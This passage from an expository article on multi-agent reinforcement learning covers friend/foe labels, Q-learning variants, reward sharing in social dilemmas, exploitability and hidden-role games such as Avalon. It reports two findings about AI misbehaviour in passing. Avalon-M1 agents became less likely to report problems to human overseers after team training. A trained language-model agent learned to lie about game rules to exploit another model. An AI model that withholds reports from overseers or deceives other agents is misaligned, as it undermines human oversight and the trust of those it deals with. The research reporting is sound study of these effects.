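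Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning on a two-player soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. After training each policy for a million steps, Littman froze it and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two minimax-Q policies won 35 and 37.5 per cent of their games against their challengers, and the two Q-learning policies won none. A fully trained minimax-Q policy should have broken even, so a million steps were not enough to train one fully.

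The proof that minimax-Q converges came later, as Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. It applies to any zero-sum game if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The learned policy is safe, but it doesn't exploit weak opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, a minimax-Q agent still picks each move with equal probability and averages 0, when it could win every round with paper. The supplement to *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* describes a newer rule that adapts to such an opponent and learns from the agent's own rewards alone, without observing the opponent's actions.

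Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the designer's label into an input. Foe-Q is minimax-Q under another name, for co-players labelled as opponents. For teammates, friend-Q uses the highest entry in the table:

V₁(s) = max over a₁, a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

This is ordinary Q-learning with the whole group treated as one agent, and it converges under the same conditions. But even correct values don't guarantee coordination. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and get a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right. These two joint actions tie for the highest value, but the robots collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Bab and Brafman (2008) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* that the original friend-Q has no way to settle such ties. One of their improved versions gives all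 agents the same ranking of joint actions. Another also makes them explore at the same time, because independent exploration disrupts coordination. If two agents each independently try a random action 10 per cent of the time, at least one is exploring in 19 per cent of steps.

Nash-Q does not need labels for the agents' roles, because their interests are learned from their rewards. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values for itself and one for every co-player. It treats the entries for a state as the payoffs of a one-step game, and uses its own payoff in a Nash equilibrium of that game as the state's value. Correlated-Q uses a correlated equilibrium instead, in which a shared signal, like a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring it.

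Both rules must choose among equilibria when there are several. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested Nash-Q on two two-player grid games. The algorithm always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. In both games, agents were more likely to find the best joint path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning.

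### What a wrong label costs in a stag hunt

The stag hunt shows how much can depend on the label. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does:

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A friend-Q agent picks the stag because 4 is the highest entry. A foe-Q agent compares the worst outcomes, 0 for stag and 3 for hare, and picks the hare. Randomising doesn't help it, because hunting the stag with probability p lowers its guaranteed average to 3(1 − p).

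If the friend-Q agent hunts the stag and its co-player hunts hare, the agent gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have got from hunting hare. If the foe-Q agent hunts hare and its co-player hunts the stag, the agent gets 3 instead of 4. Wrongly trusting a co-player loses three times as much reward as wrongly distrusting one. If the same mistake recurs at every step and γ is 0.9, the total discounted losses are 30 and 10. Hunting the stag has an expected reward of 4p, where p is the probability that the co-player also hunts it, so this is higher than the 3 from hunting hare only if p is above 3/4.

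Neither rule estimates that probability, and experience doesn't correct the label. The friend-Q agent's table correctly lists 0 for hunting the stag alone, but the agent always acts on the 4 for hunting it together, however often it ends up alone. The table can therefore converge even when the label is wrong.

The labels also don't match the rewards. Foe-Q treats a co-player that hunts hare as hostile, but that co-player is only being cautious. It gets 3 whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing from the agent's failure. Nash-Q has a different difficulty because the game has three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability three quarters. The agent's value is 4 in the first and 3 in the other two. If the agents select different equilibria, one may hunt the stag alone.

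"Friend" is also misleading because friend-Q assumes the co-player will do what is best for the agent, but doesn't make the agent do what is best for the co-player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from earlier, an agent's highest payoff is 4, for defecting while the co-player cooperates. A friend-Q agent therefore defects and expects the co-player to cooperate. A foe-Q agent also defects, because its worst outcome is then 0 instead of −2. The one-sided assumption in friend-Q makes no difference when the agents have a common reward, because whatever is best for one is best for both.

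### The criticism of the classical rules

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) wrote in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that extensions of Q-learning had done well in zero-sum and common-reward games but less well in general-sum games. Their earlier survey explains why the theory has trouble with general-sum games. Nash-Q's convergence proof requires every stage game that comes up during learning to have either a joint action that is best for everyone or an equilibrium in which no agent suffers if another deviates from it. A designer can hardly check this in advance, and natural examples outside common-reward and zero-sum games are hard to find. If there are several equally good equilibria, the agents also need something outside the learning rule to choose one, and Shoham and colleagues ask why learning should be used for coordination at all in that case.

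They also questioned whether convergence to an equilibrium is the right goal. Their example is a rock-paper-scissors championship that drew 495 people to Toronto in 2005. A player who chose each move with equal probability would have had an even chance in every match, and so would have been unlikely to win the tournament. The winner described trying to read opponents' minds. An agent can also influence what its co-players learn, which these rules don't take into account.

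Shoham and colleagues wanted researchers to say which of five questions they were answering: how to compute an equilibrium, how people learn, which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, how a designer should control a team, or how one agent should earn a high reward among others. The fourth and fifth correspond roughly to the "friend" and "foe" cases, though the fifth also covers other agents that are neither.

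The replies accepted much of this but disagreed about its scope. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, considered some of the categories important for economics and others not. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that game theory covers only part of the field. Stone worked on simulated robot soccer, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes ten decisions per second with incomplete information. Nobody could compute an equilibrium for this game, so the designer has to decide which parts of the problem the agents should learn. In Stone's system, they learned how and where to pass. The example extends the field beyond game theory, but it doesn't weaken the criticism, because soccer teams are fixed and everyone knows who is on which side.

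Littman has since largely agreed that the general-sum case is difficult. The retrospective on minimax-Q says it is "not really clear" that this case has a meaningful solution. Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on just one assumption about co-players. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) presented one such method, M-Qubed, in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*. It balances limiting losses, playing well against the co-player's expected behaviour, and taking risks that may pay off. It observes co-players' actions but not their payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich designed it for repeated games with a payoff table, which are much simpler than soccer.

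### Critics for partners and opponents

A table of joint actions soon becomes too large. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. Deep learning replaces the tables with neural networks. Many systems use an actor network, which is the agent's policy, and a critic network, which estimates returns to guide the actor's training. The agent needs only the actor during play, so the critic can use information that the agent won't have while playing, such as its co-players' observations and actions. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

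The designer has to decide whether agents share a critic. According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), COMA uses one critic for all agents. In a common-reward game, this avoids training a separate critic for each agent, since one estimate is right for every agent. If the agents later get different rewards, a critic with a single output can no longer be right for all of them.

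Two opponents can also share a critic. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) describes a set-up in which one agent's updates raise the critic's estimate and the other's lower it, so both the rewards and the update rule set the agents against each other. If the designer made the agents partners halfway through training, the second agent would keep learning to reduce their shared reward until the sign of its update was reversed.

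MADDPG gives every agent its own critic. Lowe and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that the agents can have any rewards, including conflicting ones, because the critics learn separately. The method therefore suits mixed-motive games and needs no new code if the agents' relationship changes. The drawback is that each agent needs its own critic, whose input grows with the size of the group.

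A change in the agents' relationship would still cause problems, because MADDPG learns from a replay buffer of past experience. If two agents competed for 100,000 steps and then started sharing their rewards, the buffer would still hold the old rewards, so the critics would learn from both relationships at once. The designer would have to clear the buffer or recalculate the rewards in it.

The name MADDPG also doesn't show how many critics a study used. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) presents a cooperative version with one shared critic. A variant called M3DDPG adds a minimax step, which brings back the worst-case assumption of foe-Q. MADDPG is no longer widely used. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, although many have kept the centralised critic.

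### One network for several agents

Agents can also share the network that chooses their actions. This saves memory and lets each agent learn from the others' experience, but the network then needs an indication of which role it is playing. In *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), one model answers questions about images as a main agent, several workers and a summariser, and only short role markers in the input distinguish these agents. The cooperative framework of *Dr. MAS* (2026) allows either one model with different prompts or separate models that specialise. In both cases, the whole team receives a single reward for the outcome.

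Whether cooperating agents should share weights can depend on how long training lasts. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares shared and separate weights for two agents, a searcher and a generator, built on the language model Qwen3-8B. Both setups used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Shared weights did slightly better at first, but separate weights overtook them and kept widening their lead. The proposed explanation is that the roles could learn from each other early on but interfered with each other as they specialised.

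*Stronger-MAS* (2025) can send each agent's experience to its own model and combines two rewards:

reward of agent i = α × team reward + local reward of agent i

Here α sets the weight of the team reward. For example, a coder and a tester might share a reward for programs that pass a trusted set of tests. The coder also gets a reward when its own code passes, and the tester gets one when a correct reference program passes the tester's tests. These local rewards make it easier to identify each agent's contribution. But if the agents swapped jobs, the designer would have to change the local rewards and where each agent's experience is sent. If the agents used separate models, neither would have been trained for its new job.

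Opponents can also share weights, although their rewards then pull the same network in opposite directions. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains one language model on both sides of two-player zero-sum games. To keep learning stable, it subtracts each role's average reward from the reward that role receives in a game. Suppose a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest. The first player's average is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, so the model gets less credit for the advantage of moving first. If the players became partners, both averages would be wrong until they were updated to reflect the new rewards.

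A careless implementation can remove the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves this for GRPO, a training method that compares the rewards of a group of outputs. If each output contains a strategy for both players and is scored once in each role within the same group, an output that gets +1 in one role gets −1 in the other, so training raises and lowers the probability of the same text by equal amounts. Using separate copies of the model or separate groups for the two roles avoids the problem. With a common reward, the two scores would reinforce each other, so the same code can work when the players are partners and fail when they are opponents.

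### Markers, messages and sparring partners

A marker in the observations, such as Gathering's colours for teammates and opponents, lets one policy treat the two differently. This is useful if the agent has trained with both and the marker always matches the rewards. An agent that has seen only one colour has had no chance to learn what the other means, and if the rewards change while the marker stays the same, the agent has no direct sign of the change.

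With language models, prompts can assign the roles. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train up to nine agents that share one set of weights. A "CEO" agent plans the work and gives up to eight specialists written roles, such as "Data Engineer". The CEO can hire and fire specialists during a task, so jobs are flexible, but all the agents stay on the same team. Every piece of text they generate gets the same credit, which depends on their total reward. Zarov and colleagues contrast this with Kimi K2.5, whose developers train only the agent that directs the others and freeze the rest, partly because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a shared result.

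The Avalon agents coordinate through a message board and shared files, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work. With eight specialists, the model's score on a test of mathematical proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent. Across benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole group achieved about four fifths of the average gain. The groups had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks each, so a shared channel alone does not ensure that agents work well together.

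If a teammate becomes a rival, it could use open channels to read everyone's plans. Agents that had only received messages from teammates would also have had little reason to learn to doubt those messages. Even teammates can share too much. *Visual Para-Thinker++* hides the workers' reasoning from one another because they otherwise copied it instead of looking for different evidence.

Training for a common reward also did not make the Avalon agents uniformly more cooperative. In separate tests of collective action, their cooperation depended on incentives and enforcement. The agents also became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three safety scenarios, though they almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded reports to anyone outside the group, but their experiments do not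 isolate the cause.

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so the designer's choice of opponents also sets a role. One advantage is that the opponent improves as the agent does, as *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) notes about language models that play both sides, with the prompt specifying which player they are. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses self-play to train without human-written prompts. One model serves as both challenger and solver, and the training objective adds the two roles' losses, with a weight on the challenger's.

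Training against a pool of copies can also leave large gaps in an agent's experience. In Littman's soccer game, the Q-learning policy trained against another Q-learner won 76 per cent of its games against a hand-built player, more than any other policy, but it was also one of the two policies that never beat their challengers. It did well against the hand-built player because its defence happened to suit that opponent.

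The gap would be wider still if an opponent became a partner, because nobody in a pool of opponents is trying to help. A good defence in Littman's game is to stand on the square the other player wants to enter. An agent that had learned this only from opponents would probably keep blocking the other player after they became teammates.

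## What fixed relationships cost and when they are worth keeping

Fixing relationships in advance can harm learning even if no agent ever changes sides. The rewards a designer chooses before training affect what the agents manage to learn, and their training partners determine which situations they learn to handle. Some of the resulting problems are visible in the training curves, while others appear only when an agent encounters an agent it did not train with.

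### Selfish agents and mutual defection

The simplest choice is to give every agent only its own reward. Agents fixed as selfish in this way often end up defecting against one another in social dilemmas, but how often depends on the game. In Gathering, the game with apples and beams, Leibo and colleagues varied how scarce the apples were and how long a player stayed out of the game after two hits. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when hits removed the co-player for longer. These differences appeared early, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

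To see what kind of dilemma the agents faced, the researchers took peaceful policies from the mild settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings, matched them against each other, and put the average scores in a two-by-two payoff table. Most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Even against an aggressive co-player, an aggressive agent scored higher than a peaceful one, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent never got.

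Their second game, Wolfpack, has two wolves chasing a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. A larger distance or a larger bonus for joint captures led the wolves to hunt together more often. Some met first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving co-player is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so the extra capacity favoured the harder behaviour in each game. A designer who gets cooperation from small networks therefore can't assume that larger ones will cooperate too.

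Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a longer future makes cooperation easier to sustain. Gathering probably differs because the benefit of firing comes later, while the co-player is away.

Language models show the same tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on three two-player dilemmas, rewarding each agent only for its own result. All the models ended up playing greedily. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's average reward started above the reward for mutual defection and fell towards it. In a bargaining game where the players could talk, the agents truthfully told each other how much they valued the items, but each still claimed all of them.

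The loss can be total in Clean Up (also written Cleanup), a river-cleaning game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-agent version in which each episode begins with slightly too much waste in the water for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the field, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others, but if they all do, no agent gets an apple.

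Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained agents on nine such environments with different amounts of reward sharing. The column headings below give the value of a co-player's reward to an agent as a fraction of the value of its own, from 0 for selfish agents to 1 for a common reward:

| Average return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
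| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |

Selfish agents got nothing in Clean Up and about a sixth of the best return in Harvest: Open, a version of Commons Harvest. In Coop Mining they got 60 per cent of the best return, because an agent can mine iron alone and needs partners only for the more valuable gold.

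Both selfish rewards and a narrow choice of training partners can contribute to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues trained selfish agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Those that trained with a mixed pool of co-players learned to cooperate, while those that met only one other learning agent ended in mutual defection.

A designer can suspect this failure when the group's reward starts above the payoff for mutual defection, falls to that level and stays there. Each agent's updates may be working as intended, even though a falling reward in single-agent training usually means something is broken. In larger games, where the payoff for mutual defection is rarely known in advance, a designer can count a behaviour that indicates cooperation or defection, such as river tiles cleaned or shots fired, and compare the group's total reward with that of a run in which agents share some of their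 rewards. If sharing makes no difference, as in Externality Mushrooms, the agents may instead have failed to learn what was good for them.

### When sharing everything is too much

If selfishness is the problem, a common reward looks like the obvious solution. But in Clean Up, Guo and colleagues' agents got only 970 with a common reward, compared with 1780 when a co-player's apple was worth half as much to them as their own. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, had already found a similar effect. They divide agents into teams and give each agent a "credo", a set of three weights that add up to 1:

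training reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team's average reward + ω × everyone's average reward

A credo is a compact way to write a reward-sharing matrix. With six agents in three teams of two, a credo of 0.2 for self, 0 for team and 0.8 for all six agents gives an agent's own reward a weight of 0.2 + 0.8/6, or one third, and each other agent's reward a weight of 0.8/6, or about 0.13.

Radke and colleagues first tried this on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 25 agents in five teams of five, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. In each of a million episodes, every agent played one round with a randomly chosen counterpart and could see only the counterpart's team. Cooperating lowered the agent's own reward by 1, 2 or 3 and raised the other player's by 5.

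At a cost of 1, cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total by 4, and cooperating with an outsider lowers it by 1. Agents rewarded only for their team's results should therefore cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. They did learn to cooperate with teammates, but almost all of them cooperated with outsiders too. Radke and colleagues suggest that games with teammates reinforced cooperation so strongly that it carried over to games with outsiders. Alternatively, the cost may have been too small to affect what the agents learned. Averaging over five teammates shrinks it from 1 to 0.2, which is easily lost among the varying results of everyone's games.

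Agents with fully team-focused credos learned to cooperate in five of the nine tested combinations of the cost and the chance of meeting a teammate. In this game, full sharing among all 25 agents has the best possible outcome, since the group's total is highest when everyone cooperates.

In Cleanup, full sharing was not the best choice. Six agents in three teams of two trained for 160 million steps, with eight seeds for each of 21 credos. All the agents in a run had the same credo, which stayed fixed throughout. The table shows four of the credos, with the weights they imply and the average reward per agent in an episode:

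| Credo (self, team, everyone) | Weight on own reward | Weight on teammate's | Weight on each outsider's | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

These weights redistribute reward without creating any, so average rewards are comparable. A little selfishness raised the average by 33 per cent over full sharing, and strong loyalty to a team of two raised it by 30 per cent.

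The gain came from a better division of labour. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned the river and two picked apples, with each picker collecting just over 700. With the second credo, two cleaned and four picked, and each picker collected about 600. Two cleaners were enough to keep the apples growing, so the other two cleaners under full sharing could have been picking instead.

The fully sharing agents had no incentive to stay with the worse arrangement, since each would have earned more under the better one. The problem is probably credit assignment, or working out whose actions led to a reward, though Radke and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Under full sharing, an apple adds one sixth of a point to an agent's training reward whoever picks it, so a cleaner that tries picking apples gets little evidence that its own effort made a difference. Under the second credo, an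 apple it picks itself is worth one third of a point, two and a half times as much as an apple picked by another agent.

Team loyalty led to the same division of labor in a different way. With the third credo, two of the teams each had one cleaner and one picker, and the cleaner got 0.4 of a point for every apple its teammate picked. When this share fell to 0.3, only one team divided the work fully. The agents did less than two agents' worth of cleaning in total, and the four main pickers collected only a little over 400 apples each.

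The average rewards appear to be means over the eight seeds, because the differences between them match the percentage gains that Radke and colleagues report for the whole population. The apple counts and the division of labour come from a single run for each credo, chosen as typical. If four pickers collected 600 apples each, the average would be 400 per agent, well above 305.5, so some of the other runs probably did much worse.

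Choosing the best of 21 credos also tends to exaggerate the gain, but the effect is probably real. Four of the five best credos were similar mixtures with a high team weight. In related experiments in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (Radke, 2023), teams of two or three that shared everything internally did better in Cleanup than six selfish agents or one team of six. In a simpler game, agents in large teams also learned smaller differences between the values of good and bad actions, as the credit-assignment explanation predicts. Guo and colleagues also found the best return at partial sharing, using a different version of the game.

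The effect does not hold in every game. A common reward produced the highest average return in Gift Refinement and Harvest: Open. In Gift Refinement, agents can make tokens more valuable by giving them to others. Returns in that game fell by about a third as soon as agents gave a co-player's reward less weight than their own. The incentive to keep tokens probably outweighed any benefit from a clearer learning signal.

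Radke and colleagues found that their best credos also distributed rewards fairly equally. But they measured equality after agents had shared their rewards, so an agent that spent the whole episode cleaning and one that picked 600 apples could look almost equal.

Because sharing hides these differences, a designer needs to record what each agent does as well as what it receives. Warning signs include several agents doing a job that needs only one or two, and agents that contribute nothing but still get a full share, which Hughes and colleagues call the lazy agent problem. The simplest check is another run in which an agent's own reward counts about twice as much as a co-player's. If the group's total reward goes up, full sharing was limiting it.

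### Cooperators that have never met a defector

Choosing different fixed weights can solve both of these problems. Radke and colleagues' agents did well with credos that never changed during a run, and Radke tried letting agents tune their own only later. But no choice of weights gives an agent experience with co-players it never met in training. If every co-player has always cooperated, training has not shaped the agent's response to defection.

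Piche and colleagues measured outcomes in Trust-and-Split, their bargaining game with messages. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Their private rock, paper or scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then each requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, each player gets a share in proportion to its request. Over many rounds, the players do best by telling the truth and letting whoever values the coins more take them all.

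The researchers trained one set of agents on the sum of both players' rewards and another on each player's own reward. The first learned to cooperate and the second to grab everything. Their average rewards per round were:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| **Defector** | 50.6 | 27.5 |

With each other, the cooperators got almost the maximum of 50. Against defectors they got 17.5, less than the 27.5 they would have got by being equally greedy. An agent that asked for all the coins when they were worth 10 to it, and none when they were worth 1, would still average 25 against a defector, so the cooperators were probably giving up some of their valuable coins too.

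A model with no training in this game showed the same weakness. When Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the agent learned to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Sometimes the agent lied about which hand beat which, and the larger model accepted the claim.

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) found an even more lopsided result in a much simpler game. Six agents repeatedly choose whether to claim one unit of a resource or yield it. A single claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, part of the unit is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has collected the least. Agents trained to maximise a measure of fairness, with no selfish agents present, learned to always yield. This worked perfectly when they played only with each other, but a single selfish agent could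 take everything.

Claiming would have been the better response. If half of a contested unit is wasted, an agent that challenges a lone defector gets a quarter of the unit instead of nothing, and reduces the defector's share from the whole unit to a quarter. Savcı trained another group of agents against a growing collection of learned exploiters. A new exploiter trained against the finished group could take only 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share, compared with six times before. It mostly waited until the last quarter of the episode to claim, when little time was left to punish it.

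Training the fairness-based methods against defectors in the same way did not fix them, so the protection also depended on the training objective. It was weaker against a defector that claimed units at every step regardless of punishment, especially when contested units mostly went to waste.

In larger environments, the harm depends on how easily one agent can damage what the others rely on. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their own rewards. In Harvest: Open, a single defector severely reduced the others' returns by taking the last apples in each patch, which the cooperators had learned to leave. In a version with two separate rooms, it took more than one defector to do the same damage, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

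Training curves don't show this weakness, because every agent behaves as expected during training. Results that only cover agents paired with their training partners don't show it either. Researchers can test for it by freezing the trained agents and training a newcomer against them for its own reward alone, much as Littman did with the soccer policies. If the newcomer does far better than the agents it joins, they are exploitable.

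*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) states that agents that will meet unfamiliar agents need a sufficiently wide range of behaviour in training. Fixed teams make that range harder to provide. For example, Baker found that agents in fixed hard teams never learned reciprocity.

### The case for fixed roles

The case for fixing roles is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, because a minimax policy guarantees an agent a certain average return against any opponent, including those it never met in training. The guarantee extends to two opposing teams if each team can coordinate like a single player. Only an exact solution provides the full guarantee, and trained policies may fall short of it, as Littman's did.

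Mixed-motive games have no equally useful guarantee. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can guarantee itself at least 0 by always defecting, but it then gives up the 2 it could get from mutual cooperation. Piche and colleagues tested their agents against greedy and learning opponents instead of proving a worst-case bound, which they say is not straightforward to define in such games.

Fixed roles also make agents easier to score. The designer can count wins in a two-sided contest, or add up the reward when agents share one. Scoring is harder when motives are mixed, as in Trust-and-Split. Defectors there get more than cooperators against either type of co-player, so they would win any tournament between the two. But a group of only defectors gets little more than half as much as a group of cooperators. Which agents are better depends on whether the designer cares about individual success or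 the group's total.

Fixed relationships can also make credit assignment easier. If the reward weights change from one episode to the next, an agent has to work out whether a different result came from its actions or from the new weights, and constant weights remove that uncertainty. How much easier depends on which relationship the designer fixes. Du and colleagues point out that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a single team reward, and the Cleanup results show how much a shared reward can hide about each agent's contribution.

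Fixed relationships also allow specialised methods. Value Decomposition Networks, for instance, estimate a team's return as the sum of one number per agent, which makes sense only if the team has a common reward. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this method did better than selfish training in several environments but performed poorly in the harder dilemmas, where one agent's contribution depends heavily on what the others do.

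Finally, fixed roles make a system more predictable and easier to test. Six agents form 15 pairs, so if each pair could be either partners or rivals, there would be 32,768 possible patterns of relationships. A fixed design needs to work in only one of them. Knowing the rewards removes one source of surprises, though it is not enough to predict behaviour, as the effect of network size in Gathering shows. A designer of warehouse robots, for example, may have good reason to prevent some robots from allying against the others.

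Fixed roles are a good choice in any of these situations:

- The game has two sides whose rewards always add up to zero, and the agent must hold its own against unfamiliar opponents.
- One designer controls all the agents, they have a common goal, and no outsider can join them. It is still worth checking whether partial sharing makes the goal easier to learn.
- After training, the agents will have the same interests and meet the same kinds of co-players as before.
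- The study is about something else, such as a new learning rule, and changing relationships would make its effect harder to isolate.
- The study needs selfish or fully sharing agents as a baseline for judging a more flexible method.

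## Working out who is on which side when roles are hidden

In a hidden-role game, the rules put every player on a side before play begins, but some players don't know who is on which side. The rewards stay the same, but the players' beliefs about them change. An agent in such a game can't simply use friend-Q or foe-Q, because it doesn't yet know which label to give each co-player.

In Red-10, the card game that Han and colleagues study, four players get 13 cards each from a standard deck. Anyone holding a red ten is on the Landlord team, and the rest are Peasants. The first player to run out of cards wins the round for their whole team, so helping a teammate get rid of cards can be as useful as getting rid of one's own.

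Suppose an agent holds one red ten. The other is equally likely to be in any of the three remaining hands, so each co-player has a one-third chance of being the agent's teammate. One of them then makes a move that opponents make 60 per cent of the time and teammates only 20 per cent. The chance that this player is the teammate falls to:

(1/3 × 0.2) / (1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.6) = 1/7

Exactly one of the three is the teammate, so the chance for each of the other two rises to 3/7.

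An agent with no red ten starts with a harder problem because it doesn't know how many teammates it has. There is a 6/19 chance that one player holds both red tens and plays alone against three Peasants. Across all possible deals, each co-player has about a 44 per cent chance of being a fellow Peasant.

The calculation is easy once the agent knows how often teammates and opponents make each move. Those frequencies are hard to estimate because they depend on the co-players' policies, and an opponent may deliberately make moves that look friendly. The agent can estimate them by computing how a good player would act in each role, or by learning from many games in which the roles are known.

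### DeepRole and the game of Avalon

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) took the computing approach in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*. Their agent, DeepRole, plays the five-player version of *The Resistance: Avalon*, in which three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other, and one member of the Resistance, Merlin, knows everyone's role.

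In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and all five vote openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, the chosen players each secretly choose success or failure. Only Spies can choose failure, and one Spy doing so is enough to make the mission fail. Everyone learns how many players chose failure but not who they were. The Spies win after three failed missions. The Resistance wins after three successful ones, unless one of the Spies, the Assassin, then correctly guesses who Merlin is. Merlin therefore has to use what they know without making that knowledge obvious.

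DeepRole keeps a probability for every possible assignment of roles. There are ten ways to choose the two Spies, three choices of Merlin and two of the Assassin, which makes 60 assignments. They all start with the same probability, and DeepRole updates them with a version of Bayes' rule:

probability of an assignment ∝ starting probability × (0 if it is impossible, otherwise 1) × likelihood of the players' actions in those roles

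The middle term can be worked out by logic alone. Suppose an ordinary Resistance member watches two others go on a mission that fails. Before the mission, any two of the four other players could have been the Spies, which gives six possible pairs. The failure rules out the pair made up of the other two players who stayed behind. Each player on the mission is in three of the remaining five pairs, so their chance of being a Spy rises from 1/2 to 3/5. For each of the other two, it falls to 2/5.

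DeepRole needs this term because it calculates each player's likelihood separately. An assignment that puts both players on the mission in the Resistance cannot explain the failure, but neither player's likelihood would count against it, because two Resistance players would both have chosen success. Serrino and colleagues compared three versions of the agent, and the weakest lacked both this deduction and a specialised part of the neural networks.

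DeepRole uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to estimate how likely players are to take each action. The algorithm repeatedly simulates play from the current position. For each action, it adds up the "regret", which is how much more the player would have gained by taking that action instead of following its current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. If three actions have total regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their new probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

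CFR is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in games with more players. Avalon has two opposing teams, but the Resistance can't coordinate like a single player when its members don't know who else belongs to it. The 2023 theoretical paper *Hidden-Role Games* develops equilibrium concepts for such games that account for how players can communicate.

Avalon is too large to simulate to the end each time. Serrino and colleagues calculate that its players can face at least 10⁵⁶ distinguishable situations. DeepRole therefore stops each simulation at a later proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the rest of the game. It has 45 such networks, one for every combination of successful missions so far (zero to two), failed missions (zero to two) and proposals in the round (one to five).

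A value network uses the current beliefs and the identity of the proposer to estimate the Resistance's chance of winning under each of the 60 role assignments. The program then uses these estimates to calculate the value of the position for each player. Serrino and colleagues trained the networks for the end of the game first, then used them to generate training data for earlier stages. They used no records of human play.

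They then tested DeepRole on a website for Avalon players, collecting 2,189 games with mixed groups of humans and agents. The table shows how often the fifth player won, in per cent with standard errors, depending on who the other four were:

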